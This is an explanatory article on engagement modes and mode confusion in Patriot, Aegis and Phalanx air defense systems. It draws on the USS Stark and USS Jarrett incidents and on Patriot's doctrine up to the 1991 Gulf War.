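# Engagement modes and mode confusion in air and missile defense systems

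## How an air defense shot is decided, and what an engagement mode changes

An air and missile defense system combines radar, computers and weapons to find aircraft and missiles and destroy the hostile ones. Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in 1984, fires guided missiles from trailer-mounted launchers. Aegis is the radar and computer system that directs the missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a single ship at very short range. On all three, the crew can choose the engagement mode, which determines whether the system may fire by itself or needs an operator's approval.

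Crews sometimes expect the machine to wait for them when it will not, or know that it is on automatic but fail to foresee what it will do next. Researchers call this mode confusion. It became a serious question for the US Army after Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the three aviators aboard.

### From radar echo to intercept

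The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early manual for Patriot crews, divides an engagement into nine events, from searching for targets to checking whether the target was destroyed. Other systems differ in detail, but eight steps cover most of what happens. In a Patriot battery, an officer and an enlisted operator sit at the consoles. One starts and monitors engagements while the other watches for friendly aircraft. A battalion headquarters with similar consoles coordinates up to six batteries.

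1. Detect. The radar sweeps an assigned sector under computer control. The crew can narrow the sector, though the Army advised against it, because a smaller search finds targets later.
2. Track. The computer joins repeated echoes into a track, its running record of one object, and sends it to the battalion, where another computer tries to match it with tracks from other radars. An operator can delete a track. If a real object is there, the radar will probably find it again. A false track has no real object behind it.
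3. Classify. The computer judges what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
4. Identify. The computer, an operator or a higher headquarters judges whose object it is: friendly, hostile or unknown.
5. Assign a weapon. The computer ranks the threats, re-evaluates the ranking every second, and works out which launcher can reach which target in time.
6. Authorize. An operator approves the shot, or in automatic mode the computer goes ahead without one. Engagement authority, the right to order a shot, belongs to a named level of command, which may be the battery, its battalion or an air force headquarters. The U.S. Army (2020) uses the term "kill chain" for the linked commanders who can give that order.
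7. Launch. The computer sends guidance data to the launcher, which runs its own countdown. The launcher must be on ready, since a launcher on standby cannot fire.
8. Abort. An operator can still destroy the interceptor in flight. On the Patriot of 1987, switching off the radar's transmissions destroyed every missile that the battery had in the air.

Identification protects friendly aircraft and relies partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the radar site sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. In Patriot, a valid reply to the military query known as Mode 4 automatically makes the track a "true friend", a label operators cannot assign by hand. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be off, broken or loaded with the wrong code.

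So the computer also scores each track. It adds points for friendly signs, such as flying inside a safe corridor, and subtracts points for hostile signs, such as jamming or entering a prohibited area. There are three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising tension and war, so the same aircraft on the same flight path can be given a different identity depending on which set the crew has loaded.

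This scoring has automatic and manual settings that are separate from the engagement mode. In 1987 the U.S. Army preferred automatic identification, which it considered faster and more consistent than identification by people. An operator in semi-automatic mode may therefore approve a shot at a track that only a computer has judged hostile.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

One test separates the modes. Suppose that a target appears and the operator does nothing at all. How far does the sequence run?

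| Mode | Where the sequence stops | What an inattentive crew risks |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | At the first step that needs a person | A hostile target gets through |
| Semi-automatic | After the system has tracked, ranked and recommended a target | A hostile target gets through |
| Automatic | It continues to launch if the target meets the system's criteria | The system shoots a friendly aircraft |

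In both manual and semi-automatic modes, no shot is fired unless the operator acts. In manual mode the operator has done the work and has some feel for the evidence, whereas in semi-automatic mode the system has already produced a recommendation and the operator only has to press a button. Patriot has only semi-automatic and automatic modes, so news reports of Patriot crews firing in "manual mode" usually seem to mean semi-automatic.

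*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) makes the same distinction. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, calls semi-automatic operation "in-the-loop" control because people make most of the decisions. He calls automatic operation "on-the-loop" or supervisory control because people monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. Human-factors writers also call these management by consent and management by exception.

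In automatic mode, the system fires only within limits that commanders set in advance. On Patriot, the main limit is the weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" the system launches at nothing automatically. Under "weapons tight" it launches only at tracks with a hostile identity, and under "weapons free" it may also launch at unknowns. Friendly tracks are never eligible. Aegis crews can enter much more specific rules, called doctrine statements. Much of the human judgment in an automatic engagement therefore happens hours or days before the target appears, when nobody knows what it will be.

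### A time budget

The case for letting a machine fire first is arithmetic. Take a missile flying straight at a defended site at 1,000 metres per second. The radar first sees it at 60 km, the defenders must hit it no closer than 15 km, and their interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second. Building a reliable track takes 10 seconds. These are illustrative round numbers and describe no particular weapon. The time left for a decision is

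(detection range − intercept range) ÷ target speed − intercept range ÷ interceptor speed − tracking time.

| | Missile at 1,000 m/s | Aircraft at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Target flies from 60 km to 15 km | 45 s | 180 s |
| Interceptor's flight out to 15 km | −15 s | −15 s |
| Tracking | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left to decide | 20 s | 155 s |

Classification, identification, ranking and approval must all happen within the time in the bottom row. For every threatening track, Patriot's computer similarly subtracts the interceptor's flight time from the time the target needs to reach a defended asset, and shows the crew the result as "time-to-last-launch". For the missile in the example, it would be 30 seconds at first detection and 20 once the track was firm. The 1987 version of Patriot raised an alert when this time first dropped below 10 seconds.

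Detecting the missile even slightly late can leave the crew no time to decide whether to fire. If hills hide the missile until it is 40 km away, it reaches the 15 km line in 25 seconds, and tracking and the interceptor's flight take all of that time. If hills hid the aircraft until the same distance, the crew would still have 75 seconds to decide.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT that credits an Army air defense command for its figures, allows the crew 10 to 60 seconds to confirm a track and its identity, then another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. At a total of 30 to 80 seconds, even the fastest crew would exceed the 20 seconds available against an incoming missile, while the slowest would have more than a minute to spare against an aircraft. The estimates are rough, but the difference between the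 two cases is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a good deal.

Early warning helps somewhat. Bertuccelli puts the flight time of an Iraqi Al Hussein ballistic missile at six to seven minutes, and satellites or distant radars may report the launch long before the battery's own radar detects the missile. A warned crew can choose its mode and ready its launchers, but it cannot judge a track until the radar has one. When five missiles arrive together, the crew has the same 20 seconds to judge all of them. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic fire, accepts that mass ballistic missile attacks require it, and warns that operators who distrust the machine too much can also lose the battle.

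The argument for automatic engagement is weaker against aircraft, both because there is more time to decide and because friendly aircraft share the same sky. A ballistic missile falling toward a defended site is very unlikely to be friendly. The early Patriot studies in which Hawley took part found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary air threats because its rules were "brittle", meaning that they handled ambiguous situations unreliably. A large raid by aircraft or drones could narrow the difference in time, since 155 seconds divided among thirty tracks is about five seconds each.

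All of this depends on classification. If the computer labels an aircraft as a missile, the crew believes that it has little time to act and that the target is almost certainly hostile. Both beliefs discourage the check that would expose the error.

### Mode confusion

The idea of a mode error comes from the study of ordinary mistakes with machines. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, watched people use an office copier and listed what went wrong. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980) defines a mode error as believing that a task is in one mode when it is in another. Norman classed it as a slip, an error in carrying out a sound aim, rather than a mistake in choosing what to do. His list also includes the default error, which is assuming that the standard settings apply without checking. The copier users looked at the settings mainly when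 they wanted something unusual.

Both errors carry over to weapons. A default mode is the mode a crew is in unless someone changes it. Software, standing orders or habit can set the default. The software of the 1987 Patriot, for example, set the system to "weapons tight" if nobody pressed a switch. If weapon crews behave like copier users, they will seldom check the default, and whoever chose it has decided for them.

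A mode indication is anything on the console, or in reports between crews, that shows the current mode. Indications can mislead. Norman describes how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 relied on a panel indicator that showed a relief valve as closed. The indicator showed the command sent to the valve, but the valve had stuck open. He later argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that the trouble with automation lies less in how much of it there is than in the poor feedback it gives to the people in charge.

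Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits at Ohio State University, saw that newer automation can change mode on its own when it reaches a preset target or reacts to a hazard, unlike a copier, which changes mode only when someone presses a button. An operator can therefore make an error by doing nothing. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track and anticipate what the automation will do, and called failures of this awareness "automation surprises".

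Their example is the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Bangalore. As they reconstruct it, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier. Within that band, the selection switched on "open descent", a mode nobody had chosen on purpose. It set the engines to idle and held speed by pitching the nose. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

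Sarter and Woods also put twenty airline pilots through a simulated flight with planned disruptions. During an aborted takeoff, 65 percent did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and only four pilots managed the automation correctly. One of the four said he had simply followed standard procedure. In the debriefing, some pilots accurately described the active settings but had not used that knowledge when they needed it, and Sarter and Woods call such knowledge "inert". The study shows that trained professionals can describe a system accurately and still mishandle it under pressure, but a small simulator study of airline pilots cannot give an error rate for missile crews.

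A NASA abstract, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what comes next. For air defense, it helps to group these failures by what would have prevented them.

A crew may be wrong about which mode the system is in. Operators who mistake automatic mode for semi-automatic wait for a request to approve while the missile launches, and those who make the opposite mistake wait for a launch that never comes. A clear mode indicator or a habit of reporting the mode aloud at every shift change would fix either problem.

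A crew may know which mode the system is in but miss its consequences. Suppose a battery is in automatic mode under "weapons tight" and a commander, worried about an unidentified aircraft, changes the status to "weapons free" to keep options open. In semi-automatic mode that order would widen the list of targets the crew may consider, but in automatic mode it makes every unknown track eligible for launch. A mode light would not help this commander, who already knows the mode, but training on such combinations or a display of which tracks the system will fire at next might.

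Or a crew may know both but lack the time or information to intervene. Strictly, this is not confusion, since nobody holds a wrong belief about the mode, but it can look the same from outside because the system fired and the crew did not stop it. Hawley adds that operators who have only been monitoring notice trouble later and take longer to step back in. In the worked example, they would have 20 seconds before launch and another 15 to abort. If the console shows a hostile missile and nothing contradicts it, doubling that time would change little. A report from another radar site that a friendly aircraft was at that position would change a great deal if it arrived within the 35 seconds.

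## The Phalanx gun on USS Stark (1987) and USS Jarrett (1991)

A ship under missile attack can have even less time than a Patriot battery. Phalanx, its last defense, is a multi-barreled 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars in a dome on top. It fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. An Exocet, the French-made missile that Iraq fired at USS *Stark*, flies at about 600 miles an hour and covers that mile in six seconds.

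In 1987 the gun on USS *Stark* did not fire when two Exocet missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. In 1991 the gun on USS *Jarrett* fired without anyone's approval and hit an American battleship.

### Automatic, manual and standby

In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for targets, identifies threats, fires at them and assesses whether it has destroyed them without an operator, though an operator can still break off the engagement. In manual mode, the gun also searches for targets and identifies threats, but it only recommends firing, and the operator fires it. "Manual" on Phalanx therefore means roughly what "semi-automatic" means on Patriot. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* lists a third, fully manual mode, but the Navy counts only two as primary.

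Standby is a separate setting, and the gun will not fire until someone switches it to another. It is unclear what else the gun does on standby. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an article comparing the official inquiries into the attack, the gun searches for targets even on standby. The Navy blacked out part of the sentence about standby in its own investigation report before releasing it.

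The risk of automatic fire worried auditors before the gun entered service. The Press (1974), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, had found that Phalanx tended to lock on to nearby ships because radar reflections from large objects resembled a target. The auditors were especially concerned about ships sailing in groups. The Navy said it was working on the problem. Congressman Les Aspin saw no urgent need for "an automatic gun that attacks islands and friendly ships."

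### The attack on the Stark

On 17 May 1987 the frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf, where Iraq and Iran had been attacking shipping during their war. An Iraqi Mirage F-1 fired two Exocet missiles at it. The attack killed 37 people and wounded 21, according to *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019). The first missile's warhead failed to explode, but its unburned fuel spread fire deep inside the ship.

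Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation, which held hearings within three weeks of the attack. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy with the opinions and many technical findings blacked out, but the sequence of events is legible. It centers on the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defense from its combat information center while the captain was elsewhere.

| Local time | Event |
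|---|---|
| 20:50 | The sailor who operates Phalanx and a fire control radar leaves for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer |
| 20:57 | The captain leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 21:03 | With the jet 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asks to send it a warning. The tactical action officer answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody in the center notices |
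| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile. The tactical action officer notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning |
| 21:08 | The jet fires its second missile. The ship sends two radio warnings, and a sailor arms the launchers for chaff, the metallic decoy material that confuses radar |
| 21:09 | A fire control radar locks on to the jet. The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

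Phalanx stayed on standby throughout. Sharp's team found that neither the tactical action officer nor the senior fire control technician switched it even to manual. One of the ship's two fire control radars was also on standby and tracked nothing. The other stayed in search mode until the last moments. When the tactical action officer ordered someone to take the weapons control console, which no one was operating, the executive officer, the ship's second in command, was sitting in its chair and had to get up.

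The crew had about four minutes to act between the jet's turn and the first impact. A Navy spokesman, quoted in a 1987 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, said that Phalanx could fire within five seconds if the crew had "energised" it. But the watch assumed that the jet would fly past, and prepared to collect data for a report they would have to write afterward.

Considerable experience supported that assumption. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi missions of this type in the previous nine months, which had struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. But intelligence briefers had warned the *Stark*'s officers that an indiscriminate attack was a real danger, and the rules of engagement gave the captain both the right and the responsibility to defend his ship. When a Mirage approached the destroyer USS *Coontz* three days earlier, the ship's crew asked the pilot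 to identify himself, turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff.

Standby also seems to have been the default mode. The spokesman said a captain would typically leave weapons unenergised in Condition III, the state of readiness with a third of the crew on watch. The investigators found something close to mode confusion, though it concerned the whole ship and not the gun. The captain believed he had set Condition III Yellow, but the tactical action officer and the officer responsible for the weapons console believed the ship was in Condition III White. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, this is why the console was not started up. A captain who believes his ship is at the higher state of readiness has less reason to ask whether the gun is ready.

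### Where the accounts differ

Nobody disputes that one Iraqi jet fired both missiles or that the *Stark* fired nothing. Iraq maintained that the ship was inside a war zone declared by Iran. The United States replied that tracking data put it 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Sharp later gave the distance as 20 nautical miles.

Accounts also differ on how the gun was set. Three days after the attack, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because on automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he added that the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the tactical action officer did not put the gun on standby until 21:08.

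The Navy's finding deserves the most weight. Its investigators took testimony from officers and enlisted sailors and cited two exhibits for the gun's setting. Staff of the House Armed Services Committee ran a separate inquiry but heard only from enlisted sailors, because the officers under investigation declined to make statements on legal advice. Brindel also told the reporters that he had been in the command center during the attack, but the investigators found that he was in his cabin until the first missile struck.

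Whether Brindel had good reason to avoid automatic mode is a separate question from which mode the gun was in that night. Industry sources quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* objected that a crew could program the gun, in any mode, to look only for objects moving as fast as a missile. Other sources, described by the newspaper as authoritative, said that the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual. But an opinion piece in the *Los Angeles Times* (1987) argued that setting the ship's defenses to automatic would have been derelict with so many friendly aircraft about.

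In an interview a year later, reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), Brindel recalled that an American warship had come close to shooting down an Iranian airliner full of pilgrims, probably in 1985, and that senior officials had used the case to urge captains in the Gulf to show extreme restraint. The Navy could not immediately confirm the story. The U.S. Naval Institute, without relying on it, also thought that official briefings had encouraged restraint.

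Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came in near the limit of the arc that Phalanx could cover, and the *Stark* never turned to give the gun a clear shot. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its tests because of a wrongly connected wire in its elevation circuit, a fault still present that night. The crew had last fired it on 22 March and had missed a scheduled calibration firing. Sailors wrongly believed that calibration firings were allowed only in approved gunnery areas. Still, the U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was inoperable. The House committee concluded that the crew could not have ruled out a hit but could have taken steps to make one less likely. Aspin, by then the committee's chairman, named an earlier warning and a turn broadside to the jet as such steps.

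The commander of the Atlantic Fleet reprimanded Brindel and the tactical action officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

### The burst from the Jarrett

There is much less official evidence on the *Jarrett*. The main account is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of an inquiry into whether Gulf War troops had been exposed to depleted uranium, a metal used in some American ammunition. *TAB H* covers the incident in one paragraph and draws on the recollections of the former executive officer of USS *Missouri*, the ship that was hit.

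On 25 February 1991 the battleship *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi-held Faylakah Island with other American and British warships. Iraqi troops on shore launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile, and the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot it down. During the engagement the *Missouri* launched chaff. The *Jarrett*, a frigate like the *Stark*, was two to three miles off the *Missouri*'s port side with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff.

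The executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the *Missouri*. Three bounced off and left dents, and the fourth passed through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

The Pentagon never explained why the gun fired. It wrote that the gun had "malfunctioned" for "some reason", and in an earlier version of the record, *TAB H*, it blamed an "anomaly". Neither word necessarily means that a part broke. Chaff exists to give radar a false target, and a gun in automatic mode fires at whatever its computer classifies as a threat. The gun may have worked as designed but fired at something its designers had not meant it to shoot. The public record cannot settle the question without a technical report.

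The time of the burst is also uncertain. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in a second alarm later that afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left. In this account, another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The *Missouri* launched chaff, which fell between it and the *Jarrett*, whose gun was already on automatic. If this is right, the ships were reacting to a fire on shore. But the same outlet's article on the modes ties the burst to a Silkworm attack, as the Pentagon does.

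No official account records what the *Jarrett*'s crew believed. They may well have known the gun's mode without foreseeing that a neighboring ship's decoy would count as a target, or that the ship itself would be in the line of fire. Being able to break off an engagement was little help, because the gun fired 50 rounds a second and an operator would have had to react within a fraction of a second.

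### A missed threat or a wrongful shot

The *Stark*'s crew had the gun in a setting that required a person to act, and nobody did, while the *Jarrett*'s crew used a setting that let the gun fire on its own, so nothing stopped it from firing at a false target. Neither setting is safer in general, and a little algebra shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose that Phalanx has picked out a target and is ready to fire. Let *p* be the chance that the target is a real attack, *a* the chance that an operator in manual mode would approve a real one in time, and *b* the chance that the operator would refuse a false one. Let *M* be the harm from a missed threat and *W* the harm from a wrongful shot. Assume that the gun shoots equally well in both modes. Switching from manual to automatic prevents some misses and removes some refusals, so it is the better choice when

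*p*(1 − *a*)*M* > (1 − *p*)*bW*.

If *M* and *W* are equal and an alert crew gets both kinds of decision right nine times in ten, automatic mode is better only when more than 90 percent of the targets are real. If the crew approves fire in time against only one real attack in ten, because the operator's chair is empty or the watch expects the jet to fly past, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the case for keeping a person in the decision depends heavily on that person being present and attentive. The *Stark*'s gun was on standby, so the ship lacked even the protection of manual mode, because someone first had to change the setting.

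The choice of mode depends on the surroundings as much as on the crew. Iraqi jets flew over American warships every day in 1987, which lowered *p*, the probability that a contact was a real threat, and favored manual. In 1991, ships that had just come under missile fire had better reason to choose automatic, but the *Missouri*'s chaff added false targets nearby. The harm from a mistaken engagement, *W*, would be enormous if the gun hit a low-flying airliner, while a burst that only dents a battleship does little harm compared with the loss of 37 lives on the *Stark*.

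False alarms also affected the *Stark*'s receiver for detecting hostile radars. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, its operator had turned off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. He saw no missile warning on his screen either. A lookout then reported the incoming missile by telephone, but the sailor who took the call did not pass the report on to the tactical action officer.

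A crew can change modes during a patrol. The U.S. Naval Institute's article argues that the tactical action officer should have put Phalanx on automatic once the jet turned toward the ship. The crew would then have judged the aircraft over several minutes, and the gun would have handled the last six seconds. But someone would have had to notice the turn, and at 21:05 nobody did. On the *Jarrett*, a similar arrangement would have required the *Missouri* to warn the crew before launching chaff, early enough for them to take the gun off automatic.

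## Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes, from design to 2003

Phalanx defends a single ship against whatever comes within about a mile, while a Patriot battery covers a wide sector of sky that friendly aircraft also cross. A Patriot crew's choice of mode therefore matters to pilots who do not know which mode the battery is in. The choice is also more complicated than on Phalanx, because the mode interacts with a separate identification setting and changes what some of the console's controls do.

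### The battery and its battalion

During an engagement, everyone who operates a Patriot battery sits in one truck-mounted shelter, the engagement control station. In the U.S. Army's 1987 description, the crew is two console operators and a third soldier who runs the radios. The station controls the radar by cable and up to eight launchers by radio. The launchers stand between 120 meters and a kilometer from the radar, and each holds four missiles, so a full battery has 32 ready to fire. Soldiers hand a launcher over to the control station by turning a key from "local" to "remote", then have one minute to get at least 90 meters away.

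The radar's antenna stays still and steers its beam electronically. The radar searches, tracks, sends IFF queries and guides the missiles, work that took nine radars in earlier systems. It must divide its time among these jobs, and the battery covers only the part of the sky that the antenna faces.

The link to the battalion makes up for some of this. The battalion's own shelter, called the information and coordination central, has no radar. Its computer matches tracks, settles conflicts over identity, and sends a battery the history of any track that another battery already has. Under "centralized" control, operators at the battalion order the shots and the batteries carry them out. When one battery fires, the battalion tells the others to cease fire on that target.

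A console light is green when the other end of this link acknowledges at least 90 percent of messages and red when it acknowledges fewer than half. A battery that loses the link has only its own radar and whatever neighboring batteries can send it directly. The Army calls such a unit "autonomous", a term that refers to its communications, not to automatic mode. The displays in the two shelters can differ even when the link works. If a battery narrows its search sector, the battalion receives an alert, but its map still shows the old boundaries.

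### Two engagement modes and a separate setting for identity

Operators select the engagement mode that their unit's standing procedures call for. In both modes, the computer keeps a "to-be-engaged queue", a list of eligible targets in order of urgency. In semi-automatic mode, an operator works down the list and presses ENGAGE for each target. In automatic mode, the computer works down the list itself, and if it cannot yet fire at the top target, it may move on to the next. An operator can still press ENGAGE to fire at a target sooner.

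Semi-automatic mode is more automated than its name suggests. Once the operator presses the switch, the computer picks a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the missile, sends a final IFF query and starts the countdown. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot, and a valid reply to the less secure Mode 1 or Mode 3 queries puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is not working, the computer skips the check and fires.

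The identification setting determines whether the computer or an operator labels the tracks. On manual, every new track stays "unknown" until an operator labels it, unless it gives a valid Mode 4 reply. A crew can combine the two settings in four ways.

| Engagement mode | Identification | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Manual | Label each track and approve each shot |
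| Semi-automatic | Automatic | Check the computer's labels and approve each shot |
| Automatic | Manual | Label each track, knowing that the label may launch a missile |
| Automatic | Automatic | Watch, and stop a wrong shot in time |

Combining automatic engagement with manual identification has odd consequences. Under "weapons tight", the computer fires at nothing until an operator presses the HOSTILE switch, but it may then launch without further approval, so labeling a track hostile can also authorize firing at it. Under "weapons free", the computer may fire at an aircraft that has not answered Mode 4 and that nobody has had time to label. These consequences follow from the published rules, not from a recorded accident.

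In automatic mode, the crew's main protection is the "operator override time", which a crew or its battalion can set from 0 to 30 seconds. A target must stay on the queue for at least that long before the computer fires at it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) discusses air defense using a ten-level scale of automation devised by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, which fits semi-automatic Patriot. At level six, the computer allows a limited time for a veto, which fits automatic mode with some override time. With the override time at zero, automatic mode moves to level seven, where the computer acts and then informs the operator. Automatic mode could therefore mean two quite different kinds of automation, depending on the override time.

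A long override time does not always help, because the computer is also supposed to fire in time to protect whatever the target threatens. The missile in the earlier worked example left 20 seconds for a decision, so the computer could not wait out an override time longer than that and still fire in time.

### What the console shows

Bertuccelli studied the console using illustrations from the U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. Each console has a round map of the airspace and groups of switches for the console mode, engagements and launchers. The engage and override buttons are directly in front of the operator. Another panel shows the weapons control status and any attack warnings. Several of these controls do more in automatic mode than in semi-automatic.

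| Control | In semi-automatic mode | In automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| ENGAGE | Starts the launch at the chosen target | Starts it sooner than the computer would |
| HOSTILE | Makes the track a candidate for approval | Makes the track eligible for launch without approval |
| HOLD, TIGHT, FREE | Changes which targets the computer recommends | Changes which targets the computer fires at |
| Launcher standby or ready | Decides whether an approved shot can leave | If a target is waiting, "ready" lets the computer launch |

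The last row is how a Patriot battery came to shoot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

The queue display can mislead operators in a similar way. Beside each target is a number of seconds labeled as its release time. In automatic mode, this is the time until the computer fires, but in semi-automatic mode it is the time until a shot first has a good chance of hitting. An operator who wrongly believed the system was in semi-automatic mode could watch the number reach zero without alarm, thinking there was still time to decide. The display gives one clue, a dash in front of the number when only the override time is holding back an automatic shot.

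The queue on the battery's screen can also be out of date. The computer keeps re-ranking the targets, but the screen shows the old order until the operator presses a switch to refresh it. In automatic mode, the computer may therefore fire next at a target other than the one at the top of the screen. A blinking track number indicates that the order has changed.

Bertuccelli thought the map gave too little immediate feedback and was cluttered, since it could show defended areas, weapons control zones, hidden terrain and predicted intercept points all at once. He made these criticisms in a class presentation and tested no operators, but the release-time column supports his complaint about feedback.

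### The inheritance from Safeguard

While working on Patriot, Hawley asked a systems engineer at the main contractor where the rules for the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted them from Safeguard, which operated briefly in the 1970s and was the first American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles to enter service. One remembered conversation is weak evidence of where the rules came from, but Hawley's comparison of the two systems' jobs does not depend on it.

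Safeguard's targets were nuclear warheads arriving at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. In a nuclear war, commanders would accept almost any risk of a wrong shot to stop a warhead. Once someone gave permission to begin, the computer ran the battle. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft and missiles share the sky and where radar clutter and jamming are common. Hawley thinks Patriot's designers included the automatic mode because it was available and because a war in Europe might have called for it. He also thinks nobody looked hard enough at how different Patriot's setting was from Safeguard's.

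His first criticism of the result is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence what the computer does. During an engagement, the operators can mostly let a shot go ahead or block it. They cannot tell the computer to fire at the clear cases and bring them the doubtful ones. Besides the override time, commanders can draw zones with their own weapons control status, rank up to 16 defended sites at battalion level, and change the preferred range for firing, but most of these settings are limits that someone enters before the target appears.

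Patriot's computer can predict that a target will pass behind a ridge before the interceptor arrives, which would probably waste the missile. It marks the target with an "M", and in 1987 the U.S. Army advised operators to use their judgment and wait for a better shot. But in automatic mode the computer does not delay the launch, so an operator who wants to follow the advice has to notice the letter and step in before the release time runs out.

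By 2003 crews could apparently also set the mode by target type. Hawley describes batteries that were on automatic specifically for ballistic missiles, which implies that crews could keep aircraft on semi-automatic. That division is sensible, but it depends on the computer classifying targets correctly, because an aircraft that it labels a missile falls under the rules for missiles.

His other criticism is that the rules are brittle in mixed airspace. Suppose a friendly jet with a broken transponder leaves its assigned corridor to escape a fighter, crosses a prohibited area and appears suddenly over a ridge. It earns no points for an IFF reply or for being in the corridor, and it can lose points for crossing the prohibited area and for "popping up". A person who knew that a damaged jet was on its way home might guess that it was friendly, but the computer cannot take that fact into account.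 Adding rules would help only in situations that someone had foreseen.

### The case for letting the computer fire

The main argument for automatic mode is the limited time available to engage an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley accepts this argument and adds that the details of such an engagement are too complex for people to take part directly. Since the computer chooses the launcher and schedules the guidance in both modes, automatic mode saves only the time a person takes to read the screen, decide and press the switch. A crew facing one missile may have that time. If six missiles arrive together and the crew has 20 seconds to check them at ten seconds each, the shortest time Bertuccelli allows, it can approve shots at only two.

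The costs of the two possible errors are also very unequal. Bertuccelli suggests that failing to fire at a real missile could cost thousands of lives, while a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. Taking 1,000 and 10 as round numbers, a crew that wanted to minimize expected deaths should fire whenever the chance that the target is a real missile exceeds

10 ÷ (1,000 + 10), or about 1 percent.

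Bertuccelli expected people who learn that a radar produces false alarms to trust it less, so he was puzzled that crews kept automatic mode on after hearing about false tracks. He suggested that the unequal consequences of errors might explain their behavior, which would make it reasonable.

The 1 percent threshold is much too low for most real cases. It applies when the missile would hit a crowded place or carry a chemical or nuclear warhead, and the interceptor would stop it. If the missile would otherwise kill ten people, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Even a crew that accepts the 1 percent threshold should hold fire when another radar shows a friendly jet at the same position. An operator can use that information, but the automatic mode may not have it.

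### From fielding to the 1991 war

Patriot's reliance on automatic mode grew over several years, and accounts disagree about when it began. According to Hawley, some in the Army had wanted automatic to be Patriot's normal mode since the late 1970s. The studies he worked on recommended against using it on ordinary aircraft, and when units received the system in January 1984, the Army told them not to use the mode. But in February 1987 the Army called automatic "the preferred engagement mode" because it expected future battles to be very intense.

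Perhaps the guidance changed within three years, or perhaps different parts of the Army gave different instructions. The manual dates from the time, while Hawley was writing three decades later, so the shift probably began before the Gulf War. It also seems to have had a different cause, since the manual describes Patriot as a defense against large numbers of attacking aircraft and barely covers ballistic missiles.

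According to CSIS, a research institute in Washington, the Army upgraded Patriot's software in 1986 to engage short-range ballistic missiles, tested it that September by intercepting a Lance missile, and deployed the new version in July 1988. Automatic mode was well suited to this new task, which the same crew handled from the same control station they used against aircraft.

In 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Patriot crews engaged them in what Hawley and colleagues call a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". They present the results as a dramatic success for automation. By 2007 Hawley was calling it a "seeming success", and in 2017 he declined to discuss how well Patriot had done. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist quoted by Bertuccelli, thought the intercept rate might have been zero. But the Army's confidence in automatic mode came from a general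 belief that the mode had worked in the war.

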